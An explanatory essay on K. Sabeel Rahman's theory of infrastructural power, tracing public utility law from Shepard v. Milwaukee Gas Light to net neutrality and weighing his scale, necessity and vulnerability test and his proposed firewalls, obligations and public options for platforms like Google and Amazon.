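# K. Sabeel Rahman's Theory of Infrastructural Power and "The New Utilities"

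## Private power and the public utility tradition

The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman uses the term "infrastructural power" for the power that comes from controlling who gets an essential good or service, and on what terms. He argues that big banks, internet service providers and online platforms hold this power over the people and businesses that depend on them. He believes American public utility law, which developed around railroads, gasworks and waterworks, offers ways to hold such firms accountable. The sociologist Michael Mann used the same term for a state's capacity to act through society.

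Rahman makes the argument in two law review papers published in 2018. The longer one, *The New Utilities*, appeared in the *Cardozo Law Review*; he had posted it in June 2017 and circulated it in draft as "Private Power, Public Values." In it he builds a framework from financial regulation and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers must carry all traffic on equal terms) and applies it to companies such as Google, Amazon and Uber. The shorter paper, *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, appeared in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* symposium on public utilities. There he simplifies the framework into a method for any sector, including city water, and identifies infrastructural goods by their scale, necessity and vulnerability. He adds that regulators should answer more directly to the public.

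Rahman was an assistant professor at Brooklyn Law School when the papers came out and, by his own account, ran the think tank Demos from 2018 to 2021. He then served until 2023 in the Biden administration's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews significant federal regulations, first as senior counselor and then as associate administrator performing the administrator's duties, and is now a professor at Cornell Law School, according to the Roosevelt Institute.

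### Domination and efficiency

Much of the theory depends on the concept of domination, which Rahman takes in *Artificial Sovereigns* from republican political thought (the philosophical tradition, not the party). In that tradition, domination means a concentration of arbitrary, unchecked power, and power is arbitrary when the people under it have no way to contest it. Even a gentle master has this power over a slave, and even a generous supplier has a far milder form of it over a customer with nowhere else to go. Rahman wants to make such power contestable rather than abolish all of it, just as constitutions try to make government power contestable through elections, separated branches and enumerated limits.

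So for Rahman, a company's power can be a problem even when its prices are low and its service is good. Writing about Amazon, Google, Facebook and Twitter in 2017, he granted that their services were popular and useful but called this "beside the point". He and the law professor Zephyr Teachout later gave the example of Facebook's new policy on fact-checking political advertisements. When Facebook announced it, candidates, parties and advertisers had to change their plans at once, as they would after a ruling by a public agency. But Facebook did not have to follow any procedure before it acted, and it could have reversed the policy the next month. Rahman and Teachout (2020), in *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, consider that degree of private control a problem "even if we trust companies to act benevolently".

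The idea goes back to the Progressive Era. Around the turn of the twentieth century, the lawyer Robert Hale, the economists John Commons and Richard Ely, and the philosopher John Dewey came to see market bargains as exercises of power. Hale attributed unequal incomes to people's unequal ability to coerce one another. According to a 2016 essay on the legal blog Balkinization, these thinkers came to see domination, more than income inequality, as the problem with industrial capitalism.

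Economists usually defend utility regulation on other grounds, as a remedy for natural monopoly, which occurs when one firm can serve a market at a lower cost than several could. Suppose that laying gas mains through a town costs $10 million and connecting one more house costs next to nothing. Two rival companies would spend $20 million on parallel pipes to the same houses, and one of them would probably fail or sell out eventually. The survivor could then charge well above cost, and some households willing to pay what their gas costs to supply would go without. A regulator prevents most of that loss by holding the price near cost. Rossi and Ricks write in their *Foreword to Revisiting the Public Utility* that this reasoning was the basis for regulating water, railroads, airlines, trucking, gas, electricity and telecommunications.

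In Rahman's view, a company that sells at cost still dominates its customers if it can cut off one it dislikes or suddenly change its terms. The efficiency view, by contrast, is that the problem of private power is largely solved once the price is right or a new technology lets competitors enter cheaply.

Richard Markovits, who contributed to the same Yale symposium, resisted this widening of the grounds for regulation. In Rossi and Ricks's summary, he warns that regulators who act on a general public interest, without first identifying a specific market failure, can misdirect resources and leave investors, consumers and workers worse off. The warning seems strongest against price controls. A commission setting gas prices can at least derive a target from efficiency theory, but not from the goal of reducing domination. The warning is weaker against a rule that forbids arbitrary refusals of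 service, because regulators can apply that rule without estimating marginal cost.

Rahman's interest in power also explains why he does not rely only on antitrust law, which breaks up dominant firms and blocks mergers so that competition can discipline the firms that remain. He explained how antitrust relates to utility regulation in The American Prospect (2016). Some goods cannot be supplied well by many small competitors. Splitting up the supplier would destroy something useful, while leaving it whole and unregulated would keep its customers dependent. Utility rules let the firm stay large but impose duties on it. Louis Brandeis, the reformer and later Supreme Court justice who attacked "the curse of bigness", accepted some consolidated industries on the same terms. Rahman and Teachout apply this argument to the technology companies, and would want some consolidation in key communications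 tools even after a breakup.

The law professor Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the Cardozo draft for Jotwell in August 2017, proposed a practical link between the two bodies of law. Policymakers can use antitrust concepts to judge when a field has become concentrated enough to deserve attention, and a standing regulator could then draw on the findings in individual antitrust cases. His example of such a regulator was an imaginary "Federal Search Commission".

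### Shepard v. Milwaukee Gas Light

Rahman's favorite illustration is an 1858 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, which he recounts most fully in a companion article on the Flint water crisis, *Infrastructural Exclusion and the Fight for the City* (2018). A private company chartered to light Milwaukee with gas refused to supply a store owner named Shepard, although his shop was already connected to the main line. The court ruled against the company.

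The ruling let the company run its own affairs and set conditions for its customers. But it had "no right to govern the people at large", in the words Rahman quotes, and its conditions had to be reasonable and just, never "capricious, arbitrary, oppressive". According to Michigan State University's *IPU Core Case Law 2017* (2018), a digest of utility decisions, the Milwaukee company had to supply gas to anyone whose premises were fit to receive it and who had complied with the company's reasonable regulations.

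Rahman reads this as a decision about government, though a lawyer could have treated the dispute as one bad bargain between a shopkeeper and a supplier. As Rahman sees it, the court saw a private body making rules for a city that had come to depend on its pipes, without the checks that a public rule-maker faces. The imbalance of power troubled reformers more than the price or terms did.

The language about governing the people supports Rahman, and so does the date. McNish (2026) begins the history of natural monopoly in 1875, seventeen years after Shepard, so the Wisconsin judges were hardly applying a settled economic doctrine. But the case supports a narrower claim than Rahman's. In the passage that Michigan State University reproduces, the court derives the duty to serve from the company's exclusive right, granted by the public, to make and sell gas in the city. A search engine or an online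 marketplace has no such grant. Extending the duty to one requires the view that dependence creates the obligation even where no legislature conferred a monopoly. Rahman holds this view, but Shepard alone does not establish it. His claim that gas was by then crucial to all social and economic life also looks overstated for 1858, when, according to the opinion, people were still lighting their homes with oil.

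Rahman's second case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let the state hand control of Chicago's harbor to a railroad, even though the legislature had made the grant by statute and included some protections for public access. The Court held that navigable waters were a public trust that the state could not abdicate. Rahman sees the same fear of private dominion here as in Shepard. The legal scholar James Huffman has argued that this broad version of the public trust doctrine rests on a misreading of the old common law. Rahman answers that the concern about power is central to the decision whether or not the Court had its history right. That works as a reply about what moved the judges, but it would not do much for a lawyer who needed the doctrine to be sound.

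### From public callings to commissions

The duty that Shepard enforced was much older than the gas industry. The common law treated certain trades, typically innkeeping and transport, as "public callings" that offered their services to the public at large. Anyone in such a trade had to serve everyone without discrimination, accept a reasonable price, and complete any service they had offered. Common carriage is the form this duty takes for carriers and networks. Rossi and Ricks quote the seventeenth-century English judge Lord Matthew Hale on ferries: the ferryman must "give attendance at due time", keep the boat in order and take a reasonable toll. In the 1870s the US Supreme Court drew on Hale's notion of a business "affected with a public interest" when it upheld Illinois's regulation of grain elevator prices in *Munn v. Illinois*. In 1887 Congress gave the new Interstate Commerce Commission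 authority over railroads, as common carriers, and over their rates.

Equal treatment and fair pricing depend on each other here, as Christopher Yoo argued in the Yale symposium. A railroad that also owns a coal mine could charge every mine, including its own, the same exorbitant freight rate without discriminating against any of them. But its own mine would be paying its parent, so the money would stay within the company, while rival mines would be paying a competitor. A ban on discrimination therefore tends to require some control of rates as well. In Rossi and Ricks's account, Yoo thinks common carriage has worked where the product is a uniform commodity, the interfaces are simple, the technology is stable, the network is already built, and demand and market shares hold steady. Industries that change quickly do not fit these conditions well.

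Courts could decide one refusal at a time, but they were poorly placed to supervise a gas or electric company from year to year. Cities tried to do this by contract, giving companies the right to dig up the streets in return for price ceilings and minimum service levels written into franchises that ran for twenty to fifty years. The economic historian Werner Troesken explains that the ceilings worked poorly because many were fixed in dollars while the general price level was falling. A cap that held prices down when the city signed the contract could have no effect fifteen years later.

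States next turned to commissions. Wisconsin's cities had welcomed the utilities until the depression of 1893, when most of the companies became very unpopular because they raised rates and cut service to survive, as Joseph Ranney recounts in *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*. John Commons and other reformers drafted state laws that gave gas and electric companies monopoly franchises in exchange for service obligations and price regulation. By the 1920s most states had commissions overseeing electric utilities on roughly these terms, according to *Washington Monthly*.

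A commission that sets rates by cost of service uses, in outline, a simple sum:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Under rate-of-return regulation, customers pay enough to cover the firm's expenses and a fair return, and no more. This also gives the firm a reason to overinvest, because every additional dollar of capital raises the profit it may collect. Economists call this the Averch-Johnson effect, and critics of regulation later emphasized it.

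Some cities and states went beyond regulating utilities through commissions and took them over, creating the first municipal authorities for electricity, transportation and water. Like reformers, electric companies promoted state regulation, but they did so to head off public takeover, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The utility magnate Samuel Insull was writing in favor of regulation by 1910. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, replying to Rahman in *Boston Review*, generalizes from this kind of evidence, arguing that utility regulation repeatedly discouraged entry, investment and innovation, and that the regulated companies often captured it for their own ends.

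Rahman concedes that some of the institutions the utility reformers built fell short, and in the Yale essay he calls for more democratic oversight to address this weakness. Whether accountable commissions would resist capture better than the old ones did is an empirical question that the history he relies on cannot settle, because the old commissions were also supposed to serve the public.

### A wide idea and how it narrowed

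Progressive reformers applied the utility idea to far more than pipes and wires. In a 2016 post on Balkinization, the legal historian William Novak lists transportation, communications, banking, energy, milk, hotels, warehouses and ice. Milk and ice were included because people needed them, though neither was obviously a natural monopoly. Novak interprets the aim as equal and affordable provision of whatever a democratic society regarded as necessary to welfare. Rahman writes that Brandeis, Hale and Commons also thought utility regulation could rest on social necessity and the vulnerability of users, as well as on economies of scale. He wants to revive this broad version of the idea.

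The category was also broad for a constitutional reason. Courts hostile to economic regulation would often tolerate price controls only for a business "affected with a public interest", so reformers had a strong incentive to expand the category. Macey and Richardson, writing on the constitutional history of utility law, cite litigation over taxicabs in 1913 and theater tickets in 1927. In the ticket case, the Supreme Court refused to expand the category further, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, called the notion "little more than a fiction". Mike Konczal, a sympathetic critic of Rahman, quotes that dissent in arguing against him that the language of utilities can distract from the moral case for regulating a market, which Konczal thinks should be made directly.

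Seven years later, in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices, the Court dropped the special category. Legislatures no longer had to show that a business was some kind of utility before regulating it. Novak argues that the concept had by then served its main purpose. Its success may have helped to narrow the concept, since reformers who wanted to regulate milk no longer needed to call it a utility. The word came to mean the water, power and telephone companies that people now associate with it.

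Economics and politics drove the second contraction. In the 1970s inflation squeezed the regulated firms, customers complained of high prices, and economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that commissions protected incumbents and wasted resources. Alfred Kahn, President Carter's chair of the Civil Aeronautics Board, set out to dismantle airline price regulation, and trucking, railroads, telephones, natural gas and electricity followed to varying degrees. Rahman attributes the change to both the new economics and the renewed political power of business, and notes that many Democrats accepted the economists' critique. The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission are gone, but much of the other regulation survived. Rossi and Ricks cite an observation from the telephone industry that surprisingly little deregulation took place.

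## How Rahman decides what counts as infrastructure

Anyone who revives the broad Progressive idea of a public utility needs some way to stop it from covering every business that people find useful. Rahman does this with a definition. In the 2017 draft of *The New Utilities*, which Pasquale quotes in his Jotwell review, a good or service counts as infrastructure if it meets three conditions:

- It has scale effects in production or provision that suggest "the need for some degree of market or firm concentration".
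- It makes a wide variety of other economic and social activities possible for the people who have access to it.
- It leaves its users open to subordination, exploitation or vulnerability if someone curtails their access.

In the published Yale essay, Rahman calls these conditions scale, necessity and vulnerability.

### What each condition adds

The scale condition explains why competition will not protect users. Bread is a necessity, but a town can support several bakers, so if one turns a customer away, the customer can go to another. Gas customers lack that alternative because a town cannot sensibly support several sets of gas mains.

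The necessity requirement excludes monopolies that matter little. A mountain may have room for only one ski lift, and skiers there depend on its owner to ski, but for hardly anything else.

Vulnerability usually follows from the other two conditions, but not always. The technical standard that lets one email system send messages to another works on an enormous scale and supports countless activities, yet nobody can withdraw it from a particular user, whereas Rahman is concerned with goods that a supplier can withhold.

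The draft joins the conditions with "and", so a good has to meet all of them. Rahman's history supports this reading, since he writes in another passage that Pasquale quotes that utility regulation followed from "a combination" of economies of scale and moral or social importance.

This makes the test narrower than the tradition it comes from. Milk and ice, which Progressive reformers treated as utilities, would probably fail on scale, and so would housing. Rahman discusses housing at length in *Constructing Citizenship* (2018), an essay on access to basic necessities. There he calls housing, water, health care and education "public goods" in a moral and political sense, and notes that they rarely come from a single provider. Tenants can be vulnerable even in a city with thousands of landlords, but the cause is often discrimination or a shortage of homes, and rules designed for one dominant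 supplier would do little about either. The scale condition makes most sense as a way to identify the necessities that utility law is suited to.

### Frischmann's economic theory

The necessity condition closely resembles an economic theory by the law professor Brett Frischmann. His *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (2005) explained infrastructure by what people do with it, whereas economists had written mostly about the cost of supplying it. A road, a lake or a piece of basic research is valuable largely as an input into other activities. Many results of those activities, such as public debate or new knowledge, benefit people who never pay for them. Markets therefore tend to favor uses whose returns someone can observe and collect.

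Suppose an internet provider spends $1 per reader to carry a volunteer-run health forum, and each reader and their family get $15 of value from it. The forum can't collect any of that value as revenue. If the provider charges it $5 per reader, the forum closes and $14 of net value per reader is lost. Frischmann argues that there are strong economic reasons to keep resources of this kind open to everyone in a community, whoever they are and whatever they plan to do.

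In *Constructing Citizenship*, Rahman adopts this idea of downstream value and connects it to the economist Amartya Sen's work on "capabilities", the real opportunities people have to live well. He adds that the more people can do with a good, the more they stand to lose without it, so a supplier's power over them grows with the good's value.

The two theories can disagree. Frischmann counts basic research as infrastructure even when nobody can withhold it, in which case Rahman's vulnerability condition would exclude it. When the Milwaukee gas company refused to light Shepard's shop, the loss to the wider public was probably trivial, so an argument from spillovers gives only a weak reason to overrule that one refusal, while Rahman's argument gives a strong one. The two theories largely agree, though, on which industries to cover. In a later post on the Yale blog Notice & Comment, Frischmann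 welcomed a casebook that brings finance and technology platforms under a broad definition of infrastructure.

### A matter of degree

Necessity and vulnerability both come in degrees, and Rahman's definition contains no threshold for either. A critic can therefore fairly ask why broadband should count as infrastructure if smartphones do not.

Pasquale argues in Jotwell that any list of utilities results from a mix of science, politics and law, and will always be somewhat in flux. Whether to treat broadband like telephone service depends partly on engineering, since electric lines might one day carry internet traffic and compete with cable. It also depends on what voters have asked for and how closely broadband resembles the services that existing statutes cover. This seems to describe accurately how legislatures decide, but it gives a company little help in predicting whether it will be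 added to the list.

Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by setting numerical thresholds. In *EU Big Tech Laws*, De Streel (2026) examines whether the European Union's Digital Markets Act is a form of utility regulation. Under that law, the EU presumes that a sufficiently large company is a "gatekeeper" if one of its core services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The exact figures are arbitrary, but companies can check whether they meet them.

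DisCo's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, a post on a technology trade association's policy blog, uses a stricter test of necessity than Rahman's. It grants that online services are highly useful but denies that they are essential, because people can forgo them. It also mentions surveys suggesting that many consumers would want a considerable amount of money to give them up. By this standard, the gas that Shepard wanted was not essential either. Rahman's condition concerns how much else a person can do with the good, which is less demanding than requiring that the person need it to survive.

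### The test applied

Rahman treats the first five goods below as infrastructure. The reasons in the cells apply his conditions, and Nike is an added example.

| Good or service | Scale | Necessity | Vulnerability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City water | A second set of pipes would be wasteful | Drinking, cooking, sanitation, most businesses | Households have no other practical supply | Passes |
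| Broadband | Networks cost a lot to build and little to share | Work, school, shopping, news | The provider can block or slow traffic | Passes |
| A too-big-to-fail bank | Doubtful for any one bank | Payments and credit | Its collapse can hurt people who never used it | Passes for Rahman, but less clearly |
| Google Search | More searches help to improve the results | Finding information and customers | A change in ranking can ruin a website | Passes, mainly for websites |
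| Amazon's marketplace | Buyers attract sellers, who attract more buyers | Selling goods online | Amazon sets the sellers' terms and competes with them | Passes, mainly for sellers |
| Nike's shoes | Some savings from size | Few other activities depend on the brand | Shoppers can buy another brand | Fails |

Size alone does not determine what Rahman counts as infrastructure. A small town's water department passes his test with perhaps a few million dollars in annual revenue, while Nike fails it with tens of billions.

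Big banks fit Rahman's criteria for infrastructure least well. A household that one big bank rejects can often open an account at another, and banking may not require firms as large as the biggest banks. The main risk to people is that a big bank will fail, which can make credit scarce even for businesses that never dealt with it. In *The New Utilities*, Rahman groups too-big-to-fail firms with internet providers, but this classification is easier to defend for the payment and credit system as a whole than for any single bank.

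The test also applies to goods and services, so when a company sells many of them, each has to be assessed separately. Amazon's marketplace may be infrastructure while the films Amazon produces are not. In *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, Rahman and Teachout leave open which parts of the technology conglomerates should count as utilities.

### Uniform goods and physical networks

DisCo would remove Google and Amazon from the list. According to its post, a utility supplies an essential and usually uniform commodity over an expensive physical network. It usually meets the customer's full demand, and it operates with government authorization. The post adds that people don't start natural gas distributors in a garage with a few friends. Electricity from a coal plant is the same as electricity from a nuclear plant, so suppliers compete mainly on price. Search engines differ from one another,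 as do social networks, and most of them tailor what they offer to each user.

These features describe gas and water companies well. But even by the post's account, the category once included transportation and wireline networks, and some state laws extend it to telephone and cable television. Rahman is arguing about what the category should include, which a list of features drawn from the companies still in it cannot settle.

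A physical network matters in Rahman's theory because it leads to concentration, but other things can also cause concentration. Someone may well write a search engine in a garage, but it will lack Google's data. Pasquale describes a loop in which more data improves a service, the better service attracts more customers, and those customers supply more data. McNish applies an updated theory of natural monopoly to the big technology companies, while most scholars and enforcers treat the companies' power as a problem of anticompetitive conduct. Simons and Ghosh, in Brookings' *Utilities for Democracy* (2020), call the companies' algorithms infrastructure because the algorithms concentrate social and political power as well as economic power.

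PYMNTS's *UK Professor* raises a more precise objection. Utilities have economies of scale on the supply side, because one network costs less than two, while platforms have them on the demand side, because users, advertisers and app developers create much of the value by taking part. Platforms also operate across industries, so a regulator would find it harder to identify which market it was supervising.

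Demand-side scale does differ from supply-side scale, but it can favor concentration just as strongly. A network of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who could contact each other. Splitting it into two separate networks of 50 leaves only 2,450, about half as many. The telephone system had this property as well as expensive wires, and it became a utility. However, the scale condition gives weaker support for leaving one company in charge when the scale is on the demand side. A rule that let users of rival networks message each other would restore the lost connections, whereas no rule would make a second set of gas mains cheap.

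### Flint

Rahman's fullest example of vulnerability involves a public body. In 2011 Michigan appointed an emergency manager to run Flint, a nearly bankrupt industrial city. Emergency managers could displace elected local officials, sell public assets and privatize services.

Flint had relied on Detroit for its water for more than five decades, Rahman writes in *The Banality of Infrastructure*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. In April 2013, Flint's emergency management agreed to buy water from a new regional authority instead, and chose to use the Flint River in the meantime. To save money, the city did not treat the river water with anti-corrosion agents. The water corroded Flint's aging lead pipes, and lead levels in the supply rose sharply. Lead can cause severe cognitive damage, especially in infants and children.

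Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality insisted for months that the water was safe. It had tended to test newer homes, which were less likely to have lead pipes, so its sample missed much of the problem. Residents depended on the city for water and on the state for information about it.

In Flint, the water kept flowing but harmed residents, so the definition covers that harm only if "curtailed" access includes dangerous service as well as refusal of service.

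A later dispute was more clearly about power than the disaster itself, which could be blamed on cost-cutting and incompetence that elected officials are also capable of. In May 2017, Flint warned 8,000 residents that it would soon turn their unpaid water bills into tax liens, the start of a process in which they could lose their homes. The elected city council approved a one-year moratorium on the liens, but a state-appointed board had the final say and rejected it.

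Private control can produce a similar dependence. In Bayonne, New Jersey, a deal with the private equity firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts paid for upgrades to the water system but raised prices by 28 percent, and liens on homes tripled. The city had planned to supervise the firm, but closed its oversight office for lack of money and staff. Rahman looks at who controls the terms on which people get a necessity and whether users can challenge those terms, so his test also covers publicly owned water systems.

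### Three kinds of platform power

Control over the internet is harder to see than control over a water main, because no platform owns the network and users seem free to go anywhere. Rahman explains how companies can still hold concentrated power there in his Georgetown paper *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018). He distinguishes transmission, gatekeeping and scoring power, and gives examples in an essay for *Logic* magazine, parts of which reappeared under the title *Technological Power in the Networked Age*.

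Transmission power is control over the flow of goods or data. Amazon has it because outside sellers rely on its shipping and logistics system to reach their customers, much as producers once relied on the railroads.

A company has gatekeeping power when it controls access to something it does not own. Google does not own the web, but so many people reach it through Google Search that a change in the ranking formula can determine whether a publisher survives. The formula also determines what readers see in their search results, and they usually don't know how it works.

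An organization has scoring power when others act on its ratings of people, firms or products. Some employers, for example, screen applicants with software that predicts who is likely to quit or cause trouble. A low score can end an application before anyone meets the applicant. Rahman warns that such scores can build in existing racial and gender bias.

Scoring power fits the definition awkwardly. The applicant is vulnerable, but the employer is the one using the service, and a small company could sell it. Scale matters if many employers rely on the same score, because then one bad rating hurts the applicant's chances with all of them. Credit rating agencies, an older example of Rahman's, fit better. A few agencies dominated the business, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that turned out to be toxic.

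Platforms' standard reply to concerns about dependence, that a rival is only a click away, applies better to users than to businesses. It is largely true for someone looking up a recipe, and more so now that people can ask an AI chatbot instead. It helps a hotel much less, because the hotel can list itself on every search engine but cannot make travelers use them. The European Commission's Google Shopping case concerned businesses in this position. In 2017 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance by favoring its own shopping service in search results, and, as de Streel notes, the decision still stood after a final court challenge in 2024.

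Social networks are harder to leave than search engines, even for ordinary users. Opening an account elsewhere takes a minute, but a person's friends, groups and event invitations stay behind. In *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, Rahman and Teachout call Google and Facebook "unavoidable" for anyone who wants to take part in modern markets and social life. That is too strong for a person who only searches the web, but much closer to the truth for a business whose customers find it on those platforms. The same service can meet the vulnerability condition for some users and not for others, so regulators would have to decide whom to protect before choosing a remedy.

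## The regulatory tools and their use on platforms

Rahman proposes three tools for regulators to use once they have decided which users of a service to protect. In the Cardozo draft, which Pasquale quotes in Jotwell, he calls them firewalls, public obligations and public options. A firewall separates the supply of a necessity from activities that could corrupt or endanger it. A public obligation is a legal duty on the supplier, such as serving everyone or charging a fair price. A public option is a basic version of the service from a public or publicly chartered provider, which gives users an alternative.

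In the Yale essay, Rahman instead lists regulatory oversight, firewalls and public options. Oversight still implies the obligations, since overseers need duties to enforce. But the new list draws attention to the enforcing agency, and so to his call for more democratic oversight.

### Firewalls

Firewalls deal with conflicts of interest and with risks that spread from one business to another. In the best-known example, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and trade securities. Rahman explains in The American Prospect that such firewalls can stop losses in one part of finance from freezing ordinary lending, as losses did in September 2008.

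*Written testimony of K. Sabeel Rahman* (Rahman, 2020), submitted to a House antitrust subcommittee, applies the idea of a firewall to Amazon. If Amazon could run its marketplace or sell its own branded goods there, but not both, it would gain little by ranking its own batteries above a rival's. A firewall has a practical advantage over a rule against discrimination because the regulator would not have to prove that any particular ranking was unfair.

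However, firewalls tend to erode. In 1999 Congress repealed the part of Glass-Steagall that kept commercial and investment banks under separate ownership. After the 2008 crisis, reformers proposed the Volcker Rule, which in Rahman's account would have capped any financial firm at 10 percent of total deposits and banned banks from trading for their own profit. Congress weakened the proposal, and the industry then lobbied hard over how regulators applied it.

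A firewall can also separate businesses that work better together. Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, cites a survey of empirical research which found that combining successive stages of production in one firm usually benefits both the firm and consumers. Rahman's counterexample is the breakup of AT&T, which he credits with helping to enable the innovations behind today's technology companies. But there was a fairly clear boundary between AT&T's local telephone networks and the long-distance and equipment businesses that depended on them, and a search engine's boundaries are harder to define. Rahman and Teachout mention separating Google from Google Maps, but a person who searches for a pharmacy might reasonably want a map in the results.

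### Public obligations and net neutrality

Some obligations forbid a supplier to discriminate or charge unfair prices. Others require it to do things it would rather not, such as serve a poor neighborhood at an affordable rate. Common carriage and net neutrality are among these obligations. Net neutrality applies much of the railroads' old duty to internet providers. Without it, Comcast could slow down a video service that competes with its cable channels, or sell Netflix a fast lane that a start-up could not afford.

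The American rules have depended on how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classifies a service. The FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a "telecommunications service", which means transmitting information of the user's choosing without changing it. An "information service" gives people the means to store, process or retrieve information. In 2010 the FCC still classified broadband as an information service, but it prohibited broadband providers from discriminating unreasonably. A federal appeals court struck down that prohibition in 2014 because, as Yoo explains, it imposed the central duty of a common carrier on companies that the FCC had not classified as carriers.

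The FCC reclassified broadband in 2015 and banned blocking, throttling and paid fast lanes. It reversed itself in 2017, then restored the 2015 approach in April 2024. In January 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit set aside the restored rules. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute for itself and concluded that broadband is an information service. A future FCC therefore can't bring the rules back just by reclassifying broadband again, and supporters probably need Congress to pass a law.

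States have preserved some obligations. California has had its own net neutrality law since 2018. New York requires internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for about $15 a month, and a federal appeals court upheld that requirement in 2024. New York's law imposes the kind of positive obligation Rahman wants, and it regulates prices openly.

Yoo thinks common carriage works best for uniform products and doubts that it suits the internet at all. A regulator who compares two customers' prices must first know that they bought the same thing. This is easy to establish for water but harder for internet traffic, which varies in bandwidth, delay, reliability and jitter (unevenness in the timing of arriving data). A two-second delay goes unnoticed in an email but disrupts a video call, so a higher price for faster delivery may reflect a better service. Companies can also respond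 to price caps by lowering quality. When regulators capped basic cable television rates, nominal prices fell, but the channels on offer also changed, and studies that adjusted for quality found that prices had in effect risen.

Yoo argues that equal treatment needs some control of rates. He points out that Tom Wheeler, the FCC chairman who insisted that the 2015 order did not regulate rates, later told senators that losing the power to review rates after the fact would gut the order. Rahman can accept Yoo's view because he already lists fair pricing as an obligation. And a ban on blocking lawful websites is easy to apply however varied the traffic is.

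The demand for uniformity is a bigger problem for Rahman's plans for platforms. He would require them to treat businesses fairly, for example by not skewing search results. But a search engine is useful because it ranks some pages about, say, hotels in Rome above others. In The American Prospect, Rahman suggests auditing the algorithms. An auditor could probably detect a bonus for Google's own services, but would find it much harder to decide whether a formula that rewards fast-loading pages is unfair to small publishers.

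In his testimony, Rahman also calls for portability, which lets users take their data elsewhere, and interoperability, which lets rival services connect. These duties are easier to specify because they don't require anyone to judge a ranking. They help people leave a platform but do less for a business whose customers stay on it.

### Public options

A public option is meant for cases in which users would remain vulnerable to a supplier's power even under decent rules. Franklin Roosevelt's public electric utilities, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, served as a "yardstick" by letting people compare a private company's prices and service with those of a nearby public provider.

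In a modern version of the public option, Chattanooga's municipal electric utility sells high-speed internet access. Rahman describes it as more affordable than private service and better directed at schools, libraries and minority communities. But Tennessee law prevented the utility from offering it beyond its electric service area. The FCC tried to override such laws in 2015, but the Sixth Circuit ruled against it in 2016, in a separate case from the later one on net neutrality. A state under pressure from private providers can therefore stop a city from expanding a successful public option.

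In finance, Rahman favors basic accounts at the post office. A public system may do little for excluded households if they can reach it only through private firms. PERI's *From Public Money to Public Rails* makes this complaint about FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, which speeds up settlement but depends on financial institutions choosing to take part.

The proposals for platforms are more speculative. Pasquale has suggested a public search engine, and the venture capitalist Nick Grossman has suggested "thinner" competitors to Uber that offer only the basic service on fair terms. Rahman admits that a public rival to Google may sound far-fetched but points to Wikipedia as evidence that nonprofit production can work at scale. A public search engine could help even with a modest share of users, because journalists and regulators could compare its results with Google's. A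 public social network would have more trouble attracting users, since people join the network their friends already use. The First Amendment would also make it difficult for a government-run network to remove posts that are abusive but legal.

### Who enforces the rules

Bayonne, New Jersey, lacked the money and staff to keep open the office meant to supervise its water deal. Rahman reports that the deal earned investors double-digit returns while households fell behind on their bills. Without the office, the city was badly placed to check whether the price increase matched the costs. A working office might not have kept prices down, because someone had to pay for the upgrades.

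Bayonne also complicates the call for democratic accountability. Its local government had made the deal itself but lacked the means to supervise it, whereas Flint's elected officials had lost control of their water. An agency that audited Google would face Bayonne's difficulty on a larger scale, since it would have to compete with Google for engineers. Rahman says new oversight bodies for platforms would need expertise in data, law, ethics and sociology, which would be expensive.

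Critics pressed Rahman on enforcement in a 2015 *Boston Review* forum about Amazon, Uber, Airbnb and similar companies. The magazine's editors, Chasman and Cohen (2015), presented his essay as extending the FCC's net neutrality ruling from internet providers to platforms. The economist Dean Baker assumed that utility regulation would mean government boards setting prices and standards, which he called misguided on economic and political grounds. The sociologist Juliet Schor argued that an app costs little to build compared with a railway, and that Uber's drivers and Airbnb's hosts own the cars and rooms. She thought this weakened the case for private ownership of the platforms, and so for regulating them while leaving them in private hands.

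Thierer called utility regulation a "failed model" and wrote that deregulating trucking, telecommunications and natural gas had saved consumers billions of dollars. If market power was the problem, he argued, antitrust law could punish abuses after they occurred and leave room for innovation.

The savings are good evidence against controls on price and entry, which were central to the regulation of airlines and trucking. They are weaker evidence against firewalls or interoperability, which can make entry easier. Thierer's warning does apply to one item in Rahman's later testimony, the use of price rules to stop platforms from selling too cheaply. Predatory pricing is a real tactic, but airline regulators also kept prices up at passengers' expense.

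Antitrust's own weakness is delay. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. By then, a rival that needed help in 2020 may have gone out of business.

In his reply to the forum, Rahman conceded that the New Deal's expert agencies had displaced democracy and were prone to capture. He distinguished the utility "model" (the old commissions and their methods) from the utility "ethos" (the aim of making private power answer to the public). Like Schor, he was drawn to cooperatives, but he thought they would need government help to get started. For example, a city might license only driver-owned ride-hailing companies.

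This concession makes Rahman's position more flexible but also harder to test. If every failure of a commission counts against the model rather than the ethos, no historical evidence could refute him. The forum reply also mostly offers possibilities rather than examples of institutions that have resisted capture.

### Banning targeted advertising

Rahman and Teachout's 2020 proposal is meant to reduce the need for constant supervision. It would bar essential infrastructure from relying on surveillance or individually targeted advertising. This is structural regulation because it changes how a platform makes money without regulating individual decisions about posts.

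Rahman and Teachout argue that a platform that sells targeted advertisements earns more when it knows more about its users and when they stay longer. Inflammatory posts keep people engaged, so the ranking system tends to promote them. They compare such a platform to a public library funded by targeted advertising. The library would record which pages people read and put the most outrageous books by the door.

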